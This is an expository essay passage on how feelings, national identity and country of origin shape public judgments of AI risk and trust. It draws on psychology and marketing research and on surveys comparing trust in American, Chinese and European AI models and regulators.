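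Public judgments of foreign AI are hard to predict because fear and anger can have opposite effects on perceived risk. Dread of a technology that seems uncontrollable should raise risk estimates, but hostility towards a rival country may lower them if it takes the form of anger. Suppose half of a group of Americans fear Chinese AI and raise their estimate of the chance of a serious attack by 10 percentage points, while the other half are angry about it and lower theirs by 8. The group's average rises by only 1 point, and a researcher who measured only "negative feelings towards China" would conclude that feelings hardly matter.

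Anger may also lead people to support a ban for reasons other than danger. In the 2001 experiment, anger increased support for punitive measures such as deporting foreigners without valid visas. An angry voter could therefore want a Chinese chatbot banned as a punishment while thinking that it poses little risk. This extrapolates from terrorism, where people had just seen thousands die, and AI may provoke weaker emotions or a different mix of them.

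### Risk and benefit ratings in Germany and China

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the same 1,100 German adults' ratings more closely. The inverse relationship held across the 71 scenarios (a correlation of −0.52) as well as across people. The researchers call the overall rating, from negative to positive, "valence" or value.

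They then predicted the average value rating of each scenario from its average risk and benefit ratings. The weights were about −0.5 for risk and +0.7 for benefit, and the two ratings together explained 96% of the variation among scenarios. This is less impressive than it looks because averaging removes most of the disagreement among individuals, as Sjöberg complained about the psychometric studies. The result is also consistent both with people adding up risks and benefits to reach an overall view and with people starting with an overall view and deriving both ratings from it.

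The wording of the scenarios is another problem, because asking people to rate the benefit of "AI destroys humanity" and the risk of "AI improves our health" comes close to building an inverse relationship between risk and benefit into the questions. Some scenarios don't fit that pattern. Germans considered valuable AI art fairly safe (−11 on a scale from −100 to +100) but useless (−38), and they saw self-driving cars as both risky (36) and beneficial (22). Such combinations should be rare if a single feeling produces all the ratings.

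*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study by the same team, used the 71 scenarios to compare 52 people in Germany with 60 in China. The researchers recruited participants through personal networks, and most were young and well educated. On average, participants in China rated the scenarios as less risky than those in Germany did (3.5 against 18.4) and more beneficial (21.5 against 7.1).

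| Sample | Risk–benefit correlation across people | Weight of risk in overall value | Weight of benefit in overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1,100 adults | −0.64 | −0.49 | +0.67 |
| Germany, 52 people | −0.34 | −0.34 | +0.72 |
| China, 60 people | −0.50 | −0.46 | +0.48 |

The inverse relationship appears in all three samples, though in the small German one it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers conclude that the Chinese participants balanced risk and benefit fairly evenly, while the Germans cared more about benefit. The larger German survey supports only part of this. Its respondents gave risk about as much weight as the Chinese participants did, and the two German samples differ on risk by more than the small German sample differs from the Chinese one. The lower Chinese weight for benefit looks better supported, but only about a dozen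 people in each country rated each scenario.

Germany and China also differ in a way that is more relevant to affect. For a scenario that people rated as neutral on both risk and benefit, the model predicts an overall value about 10 points below neutral in Germany and 10 points above it in China. People seem to like or dislike AI partly for reasons beyond its perceived risk and benefit. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government may explain part of the Chinese result, though they did not measure it. Feelings about a country could also influence judgments of AI more directly, since people who like a country tend to trust it more to regulate the technology.

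### Trust that leaves worry in place

A much larger Chinese survey fits the idea of a single feeling less well. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) analyses 10,294 valid responses from face-to-face interviews held across 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. Interviewers asked about four kinds of trust in automated technology: a general readiness to trust it, and beliefs that it is competent, means well and has integrity. They also asked about the benefits and risks of AI and whether various uses of it were acceptable.

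All four kinds of trust went with seeing more benefit, but only the belief that the technology means well went with seeing clearly less risk (a coefficient of −0.198). General readiness to trust went with seeing slightly more risk (+0.066), and beliefs about competence and integrity made no reliable difference to perceived risk. If all trust came from a good feeling, each kind should have gone with seeing less risk too. Greater knowledge of AI went with seeing both more benefit and more risk. People who saw more risk were slightly more accepting of AI (+0.055), though perceived benefit predicted acceptance much better (+0.300).

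The researchers call this "vigilant trust", meaning openness to AI combined with alertness to what could go wrong. This plausibly describes someone who uses a chatbot daily and has seen its mistakes. However, the positive links between risk, trust and acceptance are small, and they might come partly from the questionnaire. People rated both benefits and risks by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so anyone inclined to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would score high on both. The main analysis also leaves out everyone who answered "do not know" on key questions, which reduced the sample to 6,617. The excluded third probably includes many of the people who know least about AI and so rely mostly on feeling.

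The finding about people's belief that an AI system means well matters most for foreign systems, because a Chinese label lowered human-like trust, which includes that belief, in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. If the Chinese survey's pattern also holds in America, losing that trust would make a system seem riskier. A developer that responded by publishing better test scores would address a different belief.

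### When a feeling outruns its information

Judging by affect is not necessarily a mistake. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that a lifetime of learning attaches good and bad feelings to mental images, and that these feelings make decisions faster and more accurate. People with certain kinds of brain damage lack these emotional signals and make worse decisions. A nurse who feels uneasy about a hospital's AI agent may be responding to a dozen small errors she could not list.

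People can also be right to see risk and benefit as inversely related. A carefully built chatbot may make fewer harmful mistakes and give more useful answers than a carelessly built one, so someone who learns that it is safe can reasonably expect it to be useful too. The argument that risk and benefit should rise together is about which technologies a society keeps, so it has little bearing on two competing chatbots that do the same job.

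How much a feeling reveals about a danger depends on whether its source is informative about the harm in question. The nurse's unease comes from using the system. A person who has never used a foreign chatbot must get the feeling elsewhere, such as from the news or an opinion of the country. Those sources are probably poor guides to how often the chatbot gives wrong medical advice, even if they are informative about other harms.

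Several kinds of evidence would show that a feeling about an AI system went beyond the information behind it. People's danger ratings might change with something irrelevant, such as the weather on the day of the survey. The ratings might stay the same when researchers tell people that the chance of harm is a hundred times smaller. Or people might still rate a system as dangerous after learning that the frightening story they had read about it was false. Forecasts allow a stricter test, because researchers can later check whether people with stronger bad feelings about a system predicted its failures more accurately.

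A study could measure the excess as in this example, which uses invented figures. One group estimates that a chatbot gives wrong medical advice 20% of the time. Another group, chosen at random, also reads that the chatbot's maker once paid a fine for mistreating its workers, and estimates 35%. The researchers then test many chatbots and find that those from companies with such fines give wrong advice 22% of the time, against 20% for the others. The news therefore justified raising the estimate by 2 points, and the other 13 are excess. With real chatbots, the difficult part would be finding enough companies of each kind to measure the 2-point difference.

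## National identity and country of origin

People who have never used a foreign chatbot often have a firm opinion of the country it comes from, and that opinion can affect their judgment of the chatbot in four ways. They may treat origin as a sign of quality, as car buyers do when they expect a German car to be well built. They may be attached to their own country and prefer its products, like the Shanghai schoolteacher who chose Doubao to support her own country. They may be hostile to one particular country. Or they may consider what a foreign state wants and what it can force a company to do, like the Shanghai student who chose a chatbot based on which government she wanted to hide from.

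All four can push a ranking in the same direction, so researchers can tell them apart only if their surveys ask more than which system is more dangerous.

| How origin matters | What the person thinks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of quality | Products from that country are usually worse | Give people good direct evidence about the system. The label should then matter less. |
| Attachment to one's own country | I would rather use ours | Compare the domestic system with one from a foreign country that people like and think competent. They should still prefer the domestic one. |
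| Hostility to a particular country | I want nothing from them | Offer something harmless from the same country, such as a teapot. Hostile people should refuse that too. |
| Inference about the state | Their government could use this against me | Keep the country the same but change what its government could do, for example by running the system offline. The label should then matter less. |

The tests work best together. Someone who thinks Chinese goods are shoddy will refuse a Chinese teapot even without hostility toward China, so the tester has to show people that the teapot is well made before treating a refusal as a sign of hostility.

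### Origin as a sign of quality

Marketing researchers have studied the effects of country labels since the 1960s, usually by comparing how people rate products from different countries. *A Meta-Analysis of Country-of-Origin Effects* (Peterson and Jolibert, 1995) combined 1,520 results from 69 studies. On average, origin accounted for about 30% of the variation in how people rated a product's quality or reliability, and about 19% in whether they intended to buy it.

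Country of origin mattered more when people knew nothing else about the product, and more when they read a description than when they had the product in front of them, as expected if people use origin to fill in missing information. Someone who has only read about DeepSeek in the news is much like the people who saw only a description, so the effect of origin on judgments of AI could be near the high end of the range.

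*A review and meta-analysis of country-of-origin research* (Verlegh and Steenkamp, 1999) also found that origin affects perceived quality more than attitudes or buying plans. Differences in economic development were an important part of the explanation. The effect was no smaller among company buyers than among consumers, so government purchasing offices may also be affected.

In a study of Chinese electric cars in Europe, Celentano and Matarazzo describe people associating China with advanced electric car technology, but also with lower quality standards and geopolitical dependence. Chinese AI may well have the same mixed reputation.

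Most of this research measures quality, which can be a poor proxy for safety. Antonetti, Manika and Katsikeas (2019), in *Why consumer animosity reduces product quality perceptions*, point out that people may see a threatening country as competent and therefore able to make good products. Better engineering usually makes a car safer, but in a model that finds security flaws it gives a hostile government more ability to do harm. An excellent test score could therefore reassure an American who thinks Chinese models are badly made and alarm one who thinks Beijing will use them against the United States.

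### Attachment to one's own country

In 1987 the marketing researchers Terence Shimp and Subhash Sharma introduced the term "consumer ethnocentrism" for the belief that buying foreign products is wrong because it costs domestic jobs, hurts the economy and is unpatriotic. They measured it with a questionnaire, the CETSCALE, which asks people how far they agree with such statements. The belief applies to all foreign goods, whether they come from a friendly or a hostile country. *A meta-analysis of consumer ethnocentrism across 57 countries* (Balabanis and Siamagka, 2022) analysed 240 studies and concluded that consumer ethnocentrism is universal.

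*Consumer ethnocentrism on product judgment and willingness to buy*, a meta-analysis with 15,585 participants, found that more ethnocentric people rated domestic products higher and foreign products lower. They were more willing to buy domestic products, but not reliably less willing to buy foreign ones. This is nearly the opposite of what one might expect, which is that they would admit a foreign product is good but refuse to buy it. Whether a purchase leads to job losses has nothing to do with how well the product works, so the lower ratings of foreign products look like a distortion. Perhaps ethnocentric people still buy foreign goods when there is no good domestic alternative, as may be the case for advanced AI in most countries.

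This attachment can also strengthen or weaken while the products stay the same. In *Confidence and country*, Hampson, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed American consumers and ran two experiments in China. People who were more confident about the economy identified more strongly with their nation, and in turn preferred domestic products more. If the same holds for AI, people's trust in their own country's chatbots could fall in a recession even if the chatbots were improving.

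### Hostility to a particular country

Unlike ethnocentrism, hostility is directed at a particular country, so a Chinese consumer may happily buy a French camera but refuse a Japanese one. In *The animosity model of foreign product purchase*, Klein, Ettenson and Morris (1998) surveyed Chinese consumers in Nanjing, where Japanese troops massacred civilians in 1937, about their attitudes to Japan and Japanese products. Consumers who were more hostile to Japan were less likely to buy Japanese products, regardless of how good they thought the products were.

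Later research supports a weaker version of this claim, in which hostility to a country affects how people judge the quality of its products, but much less than it affects their willingness to buy them. In a meta-analysis of 43 samples from 18 countries, hostility had a correlation of −0.63 with willingness to buy and −0.23 with judgments of quality, which means it shared about 40% of its variation with willingness to buy and 5% with judgments of quality. *Consequences of Consumer Animosity* (2016), another meta-analysis, also found that more hostile consumers judge quality lower, and that this accounts for part of their reluctance to buy.

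How much hostility toward a country affects the perceived quality of its products may depend on the emotion involved. *Beyond anger* separated anger from fear among Chinese consumers judging Japan. In that framework, anger makes people want to strike back, for example by criticising a product to friends, while fear makes them avoid the product and think less of it. Antonetti and colleagues added contempt and disgust, again using Chinese views of Japan. Once they accounted for these, anger and fear no longer explained any of the effects on perceived quality, avoidance or criticism. People who feel contempt or disgust judge the other country to be immoral or tainted, and that judgment may spread to its products more easily than anger about a particular dispute.

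These findings matter for AI because a boycott is weak evidence that people think a product is dangerous. Sales of Japanese cars in China fell by 35% after a dispute over islands in 2012, but presumably few of the lost buyers had decided that the cars were unsafe. An American boycott of DeepSeek would be just as hard to interpret.

Hostility can still lead people to believe that something is dangerous. Psychologists have conditioned people to dislike unfamiliar groups, and these people then saw the groups as more threatening, though they had learned nothing that would justify it. The effect disappeared when people received information that did not fit the dislike. This suggests a more hopeful version of the teapot test, in which specific information about a system can keep people who dislike it from concluding that it is a threat.

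### Pride with a grievance

People can be attached to their country without being hostile to others. Psychologists distinguish satisfaction with one's nation, roughly being glad to belong to it, from collective narcissism, the belief that one's nation is great but others fail to recognise it. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

Guerra et al. compared them in Germany, Greece, Portugal and the United Kingdom, with 936 people in one study and 434 in another. People who felt that outsiders threatened their nation scored higher on both. But after the researchers statistically removed the overlap, only collective narcissism was associated with negative emotions and hostile intentions towards the groups people saw as threatening. Bertin (2022) also links national narcissism to beliefs that outsiders threaten the nation and plot against it.

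A question about national pride is probably too blunt a measure for studying judgments of AI. Two Americans may both be proud of OpenAI, but one is simply pleased that it is American, while the other thinks the world owes American technology more respect and takes praise of a Chinese model as an insult. Research on collective narcissism suggests that the second is more likely to suspect the Chinese model of being part of a plot, though the European studies were about groups of people, not software.

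### Nuclear weapons in friendly and unfriendly hands

The strongest case for taking country of origin seriously comes from international relations. In 1995 the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. As a constructivist, Wendt thinks states' interests and fears depend on shared ideas about who is a friend and who is an enemy. Realists, whom he was arguing against, put more weight on each side's military power.

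Wendt's ranking of North Korea as a greater threat than Britain is compatible with defining threat as ability combined with intent. Britain has a hundred times as many weapons in his example. People who multiply the number of weapons by the chance of their use against America will still rank North Korea higher if they think it is more than a hundred times as likely to use them. Americans have some reason to think that, since North Korea has threatened them and Britain has been their ally for generations. The example therefore doesn't show whether identity matters by itself or people use it as a quick estimate of intent.

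Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero (2007), in *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception*, tested realist and constructivist theories of threat in three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States. The results partly supported both. People saw more threat when their side was militarily weak, as realists predict, and less threat when they shared an identity with the other side, as constructivists predict. Shared identity also made them more willing to cooperate on economic policy.

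In two of the three experiments, power and identity interacted, meaning the effect of one depended on the other. Wendt's example makes sense only with an interaction of this kind. If the effects of identity and power simply added together, a shared identity would lower the threat from every arsenal by the same amount, and another hundred British weapons would alarm Americans as much as another hundred North Korean ones. The interaction did not appear in the other experiment, so it may not hold generally.

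The effect of power is also less simple than in the realist account. Russian elites who feel that their country's power is rising are more likely to see the United States, Ukraine and NATO as threatening, and Americans in an experiment saw more threat when their country's power was rising than when it was declining. A larger American lead in AI may therefore not make Americans worry less about Chinese AI.

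YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 American adults in late July 2026 about several countries having nuclear weapons, and about which countries already have them. Respondents' worry about a country was only loosely related to its nuclear arsenal.

| Country | Very or somewhat concerned about it having nuclear weapons | Identify it as nuclear-armed |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 85% | 60% |
| Iran | 82% | not reported |
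| Pakistan | 72% | 34% |
| Saudi Arabia | 69% | not reported |
| Israel | 64% | 45% |
| Ukraine | 51% | not reported |
| United Kingdom | not reported | 39% |
| France | not reported | 33% |

At least 38% of respondents were concerned about Pakistan having nuclear weapons but did not identify it as a country that has them. Iran, which has no known nuclear weapons, caused almost as much concern as North Korea, which has tested several. The war under way in Iran at the time probably raised concern about Iran.

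The poll has no figure for Britain or France, so it cannot settle Wendt's comparison. The results for Israel and Ukraine suggest that friendship lowers concern without removing it, since 64% of Americans were worried about Israel having weapons and 51% about Ukraine having them, though the US government has armed both countries. Some of that concern may not be about intent. A person can trust Pakistan's government and still fear that someone will steal a warhead, just as a person can trust an AI company and fear that someone will steal its model.

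### Vaccines, TikTok and Huawei

Researchers have used COVID-19 vaccines to measure how country of origin affects people's choices. *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment from July 2020, before any vaccine was available in the United States. The researchers showed 1,971 American adults five pairs of hypothetical vaccines, and for each pair people could choose either vaccine or neither. Seven features varied independently and at random, including origin, efficacy and the risk of severe side effects. Chinese and American vaccines therefore had the same mix of efficacy on average, and any difference in how often people chose them came from the origin label.

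| Change in the vaccine | Change in the probability that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Efficacy of 90% instead of 50% | +16 points |
| Efficacy of 70% instead of 50% | +7 points |
| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 people instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 points |
| British instead of American | −4 points |
| Chinese instead of American | −13 points |

Chinese origin reduced a vaccine's appeal about as much as a fall in efficacy from 90% to roughly 60%, and nearly twice as much as a hundredfold rise in the risk of hospitalisation or death.

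Americans are not usually hostile to Britain and have little cause to think its medicine is bad, so the 4 points the British vaccine lost roughly measure attachment to American products. The Chinese vaccine lost another 9 points for reasons specific to China. These could include doubts about quality, hostility in a year when many Americans blamed China for the pandemic, or suspicion of the Chinese government. The experiment cannot separate these causes. Stating a vaccine's efficacy does not fully remove doubts about quality, because people may not believe the number when it comes with a Chinese label. Experiments that attach country labels to AI systems face the same difficulty.

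*A choice experiment assessment of stated early response to COVID-19 vaccines* (Daziano, 2022) found a similar pattern in a larger American sample of 2,723. People preferred American and British vaccines to a German one and viewed a Chinese one very negatively. Americans evidently do not sort vaccines simply into domestic and foreign, since they preferred the British vaccine to one from Germany, which is also an ally with a strong drug industry.

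The argument over TikTok, a video app from the Chinese company ByteDance, was mostly about the Chinese state. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans say TikTok is a threat to national security* reports that concern about the app's security risk was widespread but varied with party, ideology and age. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell the app's American business or lose access to the American market. A sale would leave the videos and most of the software as they were, so the law fits a worry about who can give orders to the owner. It fits hostility toward Chinese companies nearly as well. But the law did not restrict ordinary Chinese goods, which suggests that lawmakers were more worried about control than about Chinese origin.

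The dispute over Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, concerned both the quality of its software and the Chinese state's power over the company. British engineers examined Huawei's code for years at a special centre, whose oversight board reported serious faults in the company's software engineering in 2019. Britain's cybersecurity agency did not attribute the faults to interference by the Chinese state. American officials based their case on a 2017 Chinese law that obliges organisations to help with intelligence work. Better software would have addressed the British engineers' concerns but not this one. In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei a limited part in its new mobile networks. It reversed the decision in July, after American sanctions cut the company off from some of its chip suppliers, though the equipment already in Britain's networks had not changed.

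### Nationality or worldview

The differences between Americans over TikTok raise the possibility that nationality matters less than it seems. Cultural cognition, the best-known theory of this kind, holds that people adjust their beliefs about risk to fit the values of the groups they belong to. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed it with Paul Slovic and other colleagues. They place people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists tend to doubt that industry is dangerous, because admitting it would justify restricting people and institutions they respect, while egalitarian communitarians tend to believe that it is, because they already see industry as a source of inequality.

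Such a belief can be useful to the person who holds it. One voter's opinion of climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but the voter can lose friends over the wrong opinion. The theory therefore predicts that more information may widen disagreement. Kahan, Slovic and their colleagues found this for nanotechnology in 2009. Americans who received no information did not divide much by worldview in their views of the risk, but those who read the same balanced information did. AI systems are also new to many people, so one would expect a similar split as people learn about them.

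Evidence from the United States and Spain suggests that worldview can affect judgments of threat similarly in different countries. Holbrook et al. (2017), in *Gulliver's Politics*, asked people in both countries about Syrian refugees. Compared with liberals, conservatives in each country thought refugees were more likely to be terrorists, but imagined them as physically less formidable. Conservatives' greater confidence in military and police force accounted for the difference in imagined formidability. Gries (2022), in *Beyond Power Politics*, argues more generally that ideology motivates people to see other countries as threats.

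However, nationality still has an effect that worldview does not obviously explain. In *Contentious Histories and the Perception of Threat*, American and Chinese students read invented textbook accounts of the Korean War, in which their countries fought each other. The experiment varied the source of the account (an American or a Chinese textbook) and its tone (positive or negative). The students' nationality, the source and the tone all had significant effects. In the vaccine experiment by Kreps and colleagues, the Chinese label lowered the chance of choosing a vaccine by 13 points, while Democrats were only 3 points more likely than Republicans to choose one. That comparison is loose, because it doesn't show whether Republicans minded the Chinese label more than Democrats did.

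The two explanations mostly answer different questions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people rate how dangerous a Chinese and an American chatbot are, and researchers subtract each person's rating of the American chatbot from their rating of the Chinese one. A positive number means the person thinks the Chinese chatbot is more dangerous.

| | People with a hierarchical worldview | People with an egalitarian worldview |
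|---|---|---|
| Americans | +3 | +1 |
| Chinese | −3 | −1 |

If the four groups are the same size and everyone in a group gives the same answer, nationality explains 80% of the variation. But if the researchers survey only Americans, worldview explains all of it, because nationality no longer varies. An American pollster could therefore honestly attribute fear of Chinese AI to politics, even though a researcher with data from both countries could attribute it mainly to nationality.

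Nationality probably largely determines which country's AI systems a person suspects, while worldview affects how strong the suspicion is. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, though how much each factor matters is unknown. Cultural cognition would be the better explanation if Americans with one worldview feared Chinese AI more and those with another feared American AI more. That could happen, since an egalitarian who distrusts large corporations may well think that OpenAI has more power over her life than the Chinese government does.

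## Trust in AI by country: what surveys find

If nationality largely determines whose AI a person suspects, people in different countries should suspect different systems. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this, although they measured trust rather than perceived danger. Depending on the survey, respondents rated models from a given country, particular chatbots, or governments that regulate AI.

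### Whose models people trust

In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First released a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists them as the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Poland, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. The firm did not poll in China.

People trusted models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Public First also calculated a net trust score for each country's models, the percentage of people who trusted them minus the percentage who distrusted them. *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, reports scores of +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China, which came tenth.

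Japan's first place suggests that many people were rating the country's reputation rather than its models. No Japanese chatbot is used internationally nearly as much as ChatGPT, so most of the Brazilians or Poles who said they trusted Japanese models had probably never tried one. They may still have had a sensible reason, such as Japan's record of careful engineering or a belief that the Japanese government has no hostile intentions toward them. Preferences for home models may also reflect feelings about the country in places such as Nigeria, where people have few well-known domestic models to judge.

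Favouring one's own country's models can explain only a small part of the American lead over China, even though the survey included Americans and not Chinese people. Suppose the score is an average in which the 15 countries count equally, and every American trusted American models, for a net score of +100. The other 14 countries would then average (15 × 16 − 100) / 14, or +10, which is still 18 points above China. The choice of those 14 countries matters more, since six are treaty allies of the United States, and India and Vietnam have territorial disputes with China.

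A net score also doesn't show how divided people are. China's −8 could come from 20% trust and 28% distrust, or from 42% and 50%. The Next Web describes opinion of Chinese models as split between strong trust and strong distrust, which sounds more like the second case. Among non-Americans, 19% distrusted American models. Together with the net score, this implies that roughly a third trusted them and about half neither trusted nor distrusted them.

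Doubts about China's ability probably do not explain its low score, since respondents in 11 of the 15 countries tended to think China was ahead of the United States in AI. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a Chinese label did not change functionality trust.

Most of the people who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway, so at least about one in eleven non-Americans both distrusts these systems and uses them. Some may think the benefits outweigh the danger, some may have no good alternative, and others may limit what they type, as the Shanghai student did. More than three-quarters of all respondents said it was important to keep their data inside their own country, though a person can want this for reasons of national independence without expecting harm from a foreign server.

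### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including 28,333 adults outside the United States, how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Respondents were rating governments, so they could answer without having an opinion of any AI system. The results appear in *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*.

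| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively (median) | Do not trust it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The median is the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked, so a small country counts as much as a large one. The European Union comes first although European companies make few of the leading models, but it has passed a comprehensive AI law. Trust in a regulator can evidently differ from trust in a model.

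Trust also varied widely between countries, which the medians don't show. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese adults trusted China to regulate AI, while in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it. Kenya, Nigeria, Israel and India were the only countries where at least six in ten adults trusted the United States. Many Kenyans and Nigerians must therefore trust both rivals, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people side with one power and distrust the other.

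People do not always trust their own authorities most. Pew Research Center found that people generally trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China. But Americans were, if anything, slightly more favourable to the European Union than to their own country, as 43% trusted the European Union and 40% did not, while 44% trusted the United States and 47% did not. Trust in the European Union was only slightly higher in its own member states, with a median of 54% in the nine surveyed and 48% elsewhere. About four in ten adults in Greece and Italy trusted it, compared with majorities in Nigeria and Indonesia.

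Among Americans, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States on AI regulation. A Republican president took office during the fieldwork, and partisans usually trust a government more when their own side runs it. If that explains the gap, trust in the American regulator could change after an election without any change in the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest share was 81%, in Singapore. Pew's 44% is not directly comparable, because Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively", which is a different standard from "responsibly".

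Pew's next survey ran from February to June 2026 and covered 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes growing awareness of AI and, in some places, growing concern. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, 35% the United States and 34% the European Union. China was ahead in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

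This 43% does not show that trust in China has risen sharply from the 27% of 2025, because the two medians come from different sets of countries. Together they show how much a "global" ranking of trust depends on which countries are polled. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, said that views of China had become more favourable in many middle-income countries over the past year and that this probably contributed to trust in its regulation of AI.

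### Why people who like a country trust it on AI

The 2025 data support Fagan's point to a degree. In all 25 countries, people with a favourable view of China were likelier to trust it on AI regulation than people with an unfavourable view. The same was true of opinions of the United States in every other country, and of the European Union nearly everywhere. Pew gave these examples:

| Where people lived | Regulator | Trust among people who view it favourably | Trust among people who view it unfavourably |
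|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | United States | 57% | 12% |
| Turkey | China | 55% | 21% |
| Poland | European Union | 61% | 17% |

Pew chose these countries as illustrations, so gaps elsewhere may be smaller. Even in Turkey, over 40% of people who liked the United States did not say they trusted it on AI.

The affect heuristic would produce such gaps. A Turk who enjoys American films and had a happy holiday in Boston feels good about the United States, and that feeling could raise their rating of its AI rules, even though films and holidays are not evidence about those rules.

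Careful reasoning would also make people's opinions of a country agree with their trust in it to regulate AI. Someone who thinks that the Chinese government breaks its promises has a reason both to view China unfavourably and to doubt that it would enforce its own AI rules. This person's opinion of China summarises evidence about its government, so we would expect the two answers to agree.

The gaps could also appear if neither answer influenced the other and both had a common cause. One candidate is optimism, since some people may simply give cheerful answers to both questions. In Pew's data, people who were more excited than concerned about AI tended to trust every regulator more. In Greece, 62% of the excited and 30% of the concerned trusted the European Union; in Brazil, 58% and 30% trusted the United States; and in Mexico, 56% and 32% trusted China. Ideology is another candidate, particularly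 for trust in the United States. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15% on the left.

Age may matter most for China. In most of the countries, younger people had more favourable views of China, and in 19 of them people under 35 also trusted China more on AI than people of 50 and over did. Spain had one of the larger gaps, 54% against 21%. An invented example shows how much of the link between liking China and trusting it on AI could come from age alone. Suppose half of a country's adults are young and half are old. Among the young, 60% like China and 50% trust it on AI. Among the old, 20% like China and 20% trust it on AI. Suppose also that within each age group, people who like China are no likelier to trust it on AI than people who don't. Across the whole country, 42.5% of people who like China would still trust it on AI, compared with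 30% of those who don't.

In this example, 40 of every 100 adults like China, 30 of them young and 10 old. Of these 40, 15 young people and 2 old people trust China on AI, or about 43%. The other 60 adults are 20 young and 40 old, and 10 of the young and 8 of the old trust it, or 30%. Age therefore produces a 13-point gap between people who like China and people who don't, even though liking China has no effect on trust. Turkey's gap for China was 34 points. A single shared cause, even one as strong as age is in Spain, would probably produce a much smaller gap than that, though several together might come close.

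Researchers could control for known shared causes by comparing people of the same age, ideology and excitement about AI, but this would not separate affect from reasoning. To do that, they would have to change how people feel about a country without telling them anything about its government, then see whether their trust in its AI rules also changed.

### The same pattern in China

In a survey, Li (2025) asked people in China and the United States similar questions about the global governance of AI. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least, according to the summary in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*.

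*Institutional Trust* surveyed 405 adults in mainland China between February and April 2025, all of whom had used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product in the previous three months. Each person rated the chatbots DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on cognitive trust, which is based on a system's abilities, and affective trust, which is based on an emotional bond with it. The survey also measured institutional trust, with questions such as whether officials who deal with AI are trustworthy and whether the government and the Communist Party care about ordinary citizens.

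In the table, "low" and "high" institutional trust mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, all users | 3.58 | 3.50 | 0.08 |
| Cognitive trust, low institutional trust | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive trust, high institutional trust | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective trust, all users | 3.44 | 3.18 | 0.26 |
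| Affective trust, low institutional trust | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective trust, high institutional trust | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

DeepSeek's lead was mostly emotional, and it was much larger among people who trusted Chinese institutions. The lead was 0.21 larger for cognitive trust and 0.34 larger for affective trust in the group with high institutional trust than in the group with low institutional trust. These groups were 1.54 points apart on the institutional trust scale, so each extra point widened the lead by about 0.14 for cognitive trust and 0.22 for affective trust.

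The researchers also fitted a regression that accounted for each person rating both chatbots. Averaged over the two chatbots, a rise of one standard deviation in institutional trust went with 0.172 more cognitive trust and 0.154 more affective trust. The coefficients for the chatbot were 0.041 and 0.131 per standard deviation. Switching from ChatGPT to DeepSeek counts as two standard deviations, so these coefficients correspond to DeepSeek's leads of 0.08 and 0.26 in the table. For cognitive trust, one standard deviation in a person's view of the government therefore mattered about twice as much as switching chatbots.

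The researchers expected people with low institutional trust to favor foreign systems, which they might see as independent of the Chinese state. The averages barely support this. People with low institutional trust rated the two chatbots almost equally. People with high institutional trust also rated ChatGPT higher than the low-trust group did, at 3.62 against 3.38 for competence. This may be because some people are more trusting in general, or more inclined to agree with questionnaire statements.

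The two chatbots differ in many ways besides country of origin. People in mainland China can reach ChatGPT only through workarounds such as virtual private networks, so it may well be slower or less reliable for them, and one question on cognitive trust asked whether the system worked with few technical problems. Another question, on affective trust, asked whether people would be upset if the service stopped for an upgrade, which may measure dependence more than warmth. To isolate the effect of origin, researchers have to give people the same system under different country labels. The survey may also understate how much Chinese adults as a whole prefer domestic systems, because people too afraid of ChatGPT to use any foreign system could not take part.

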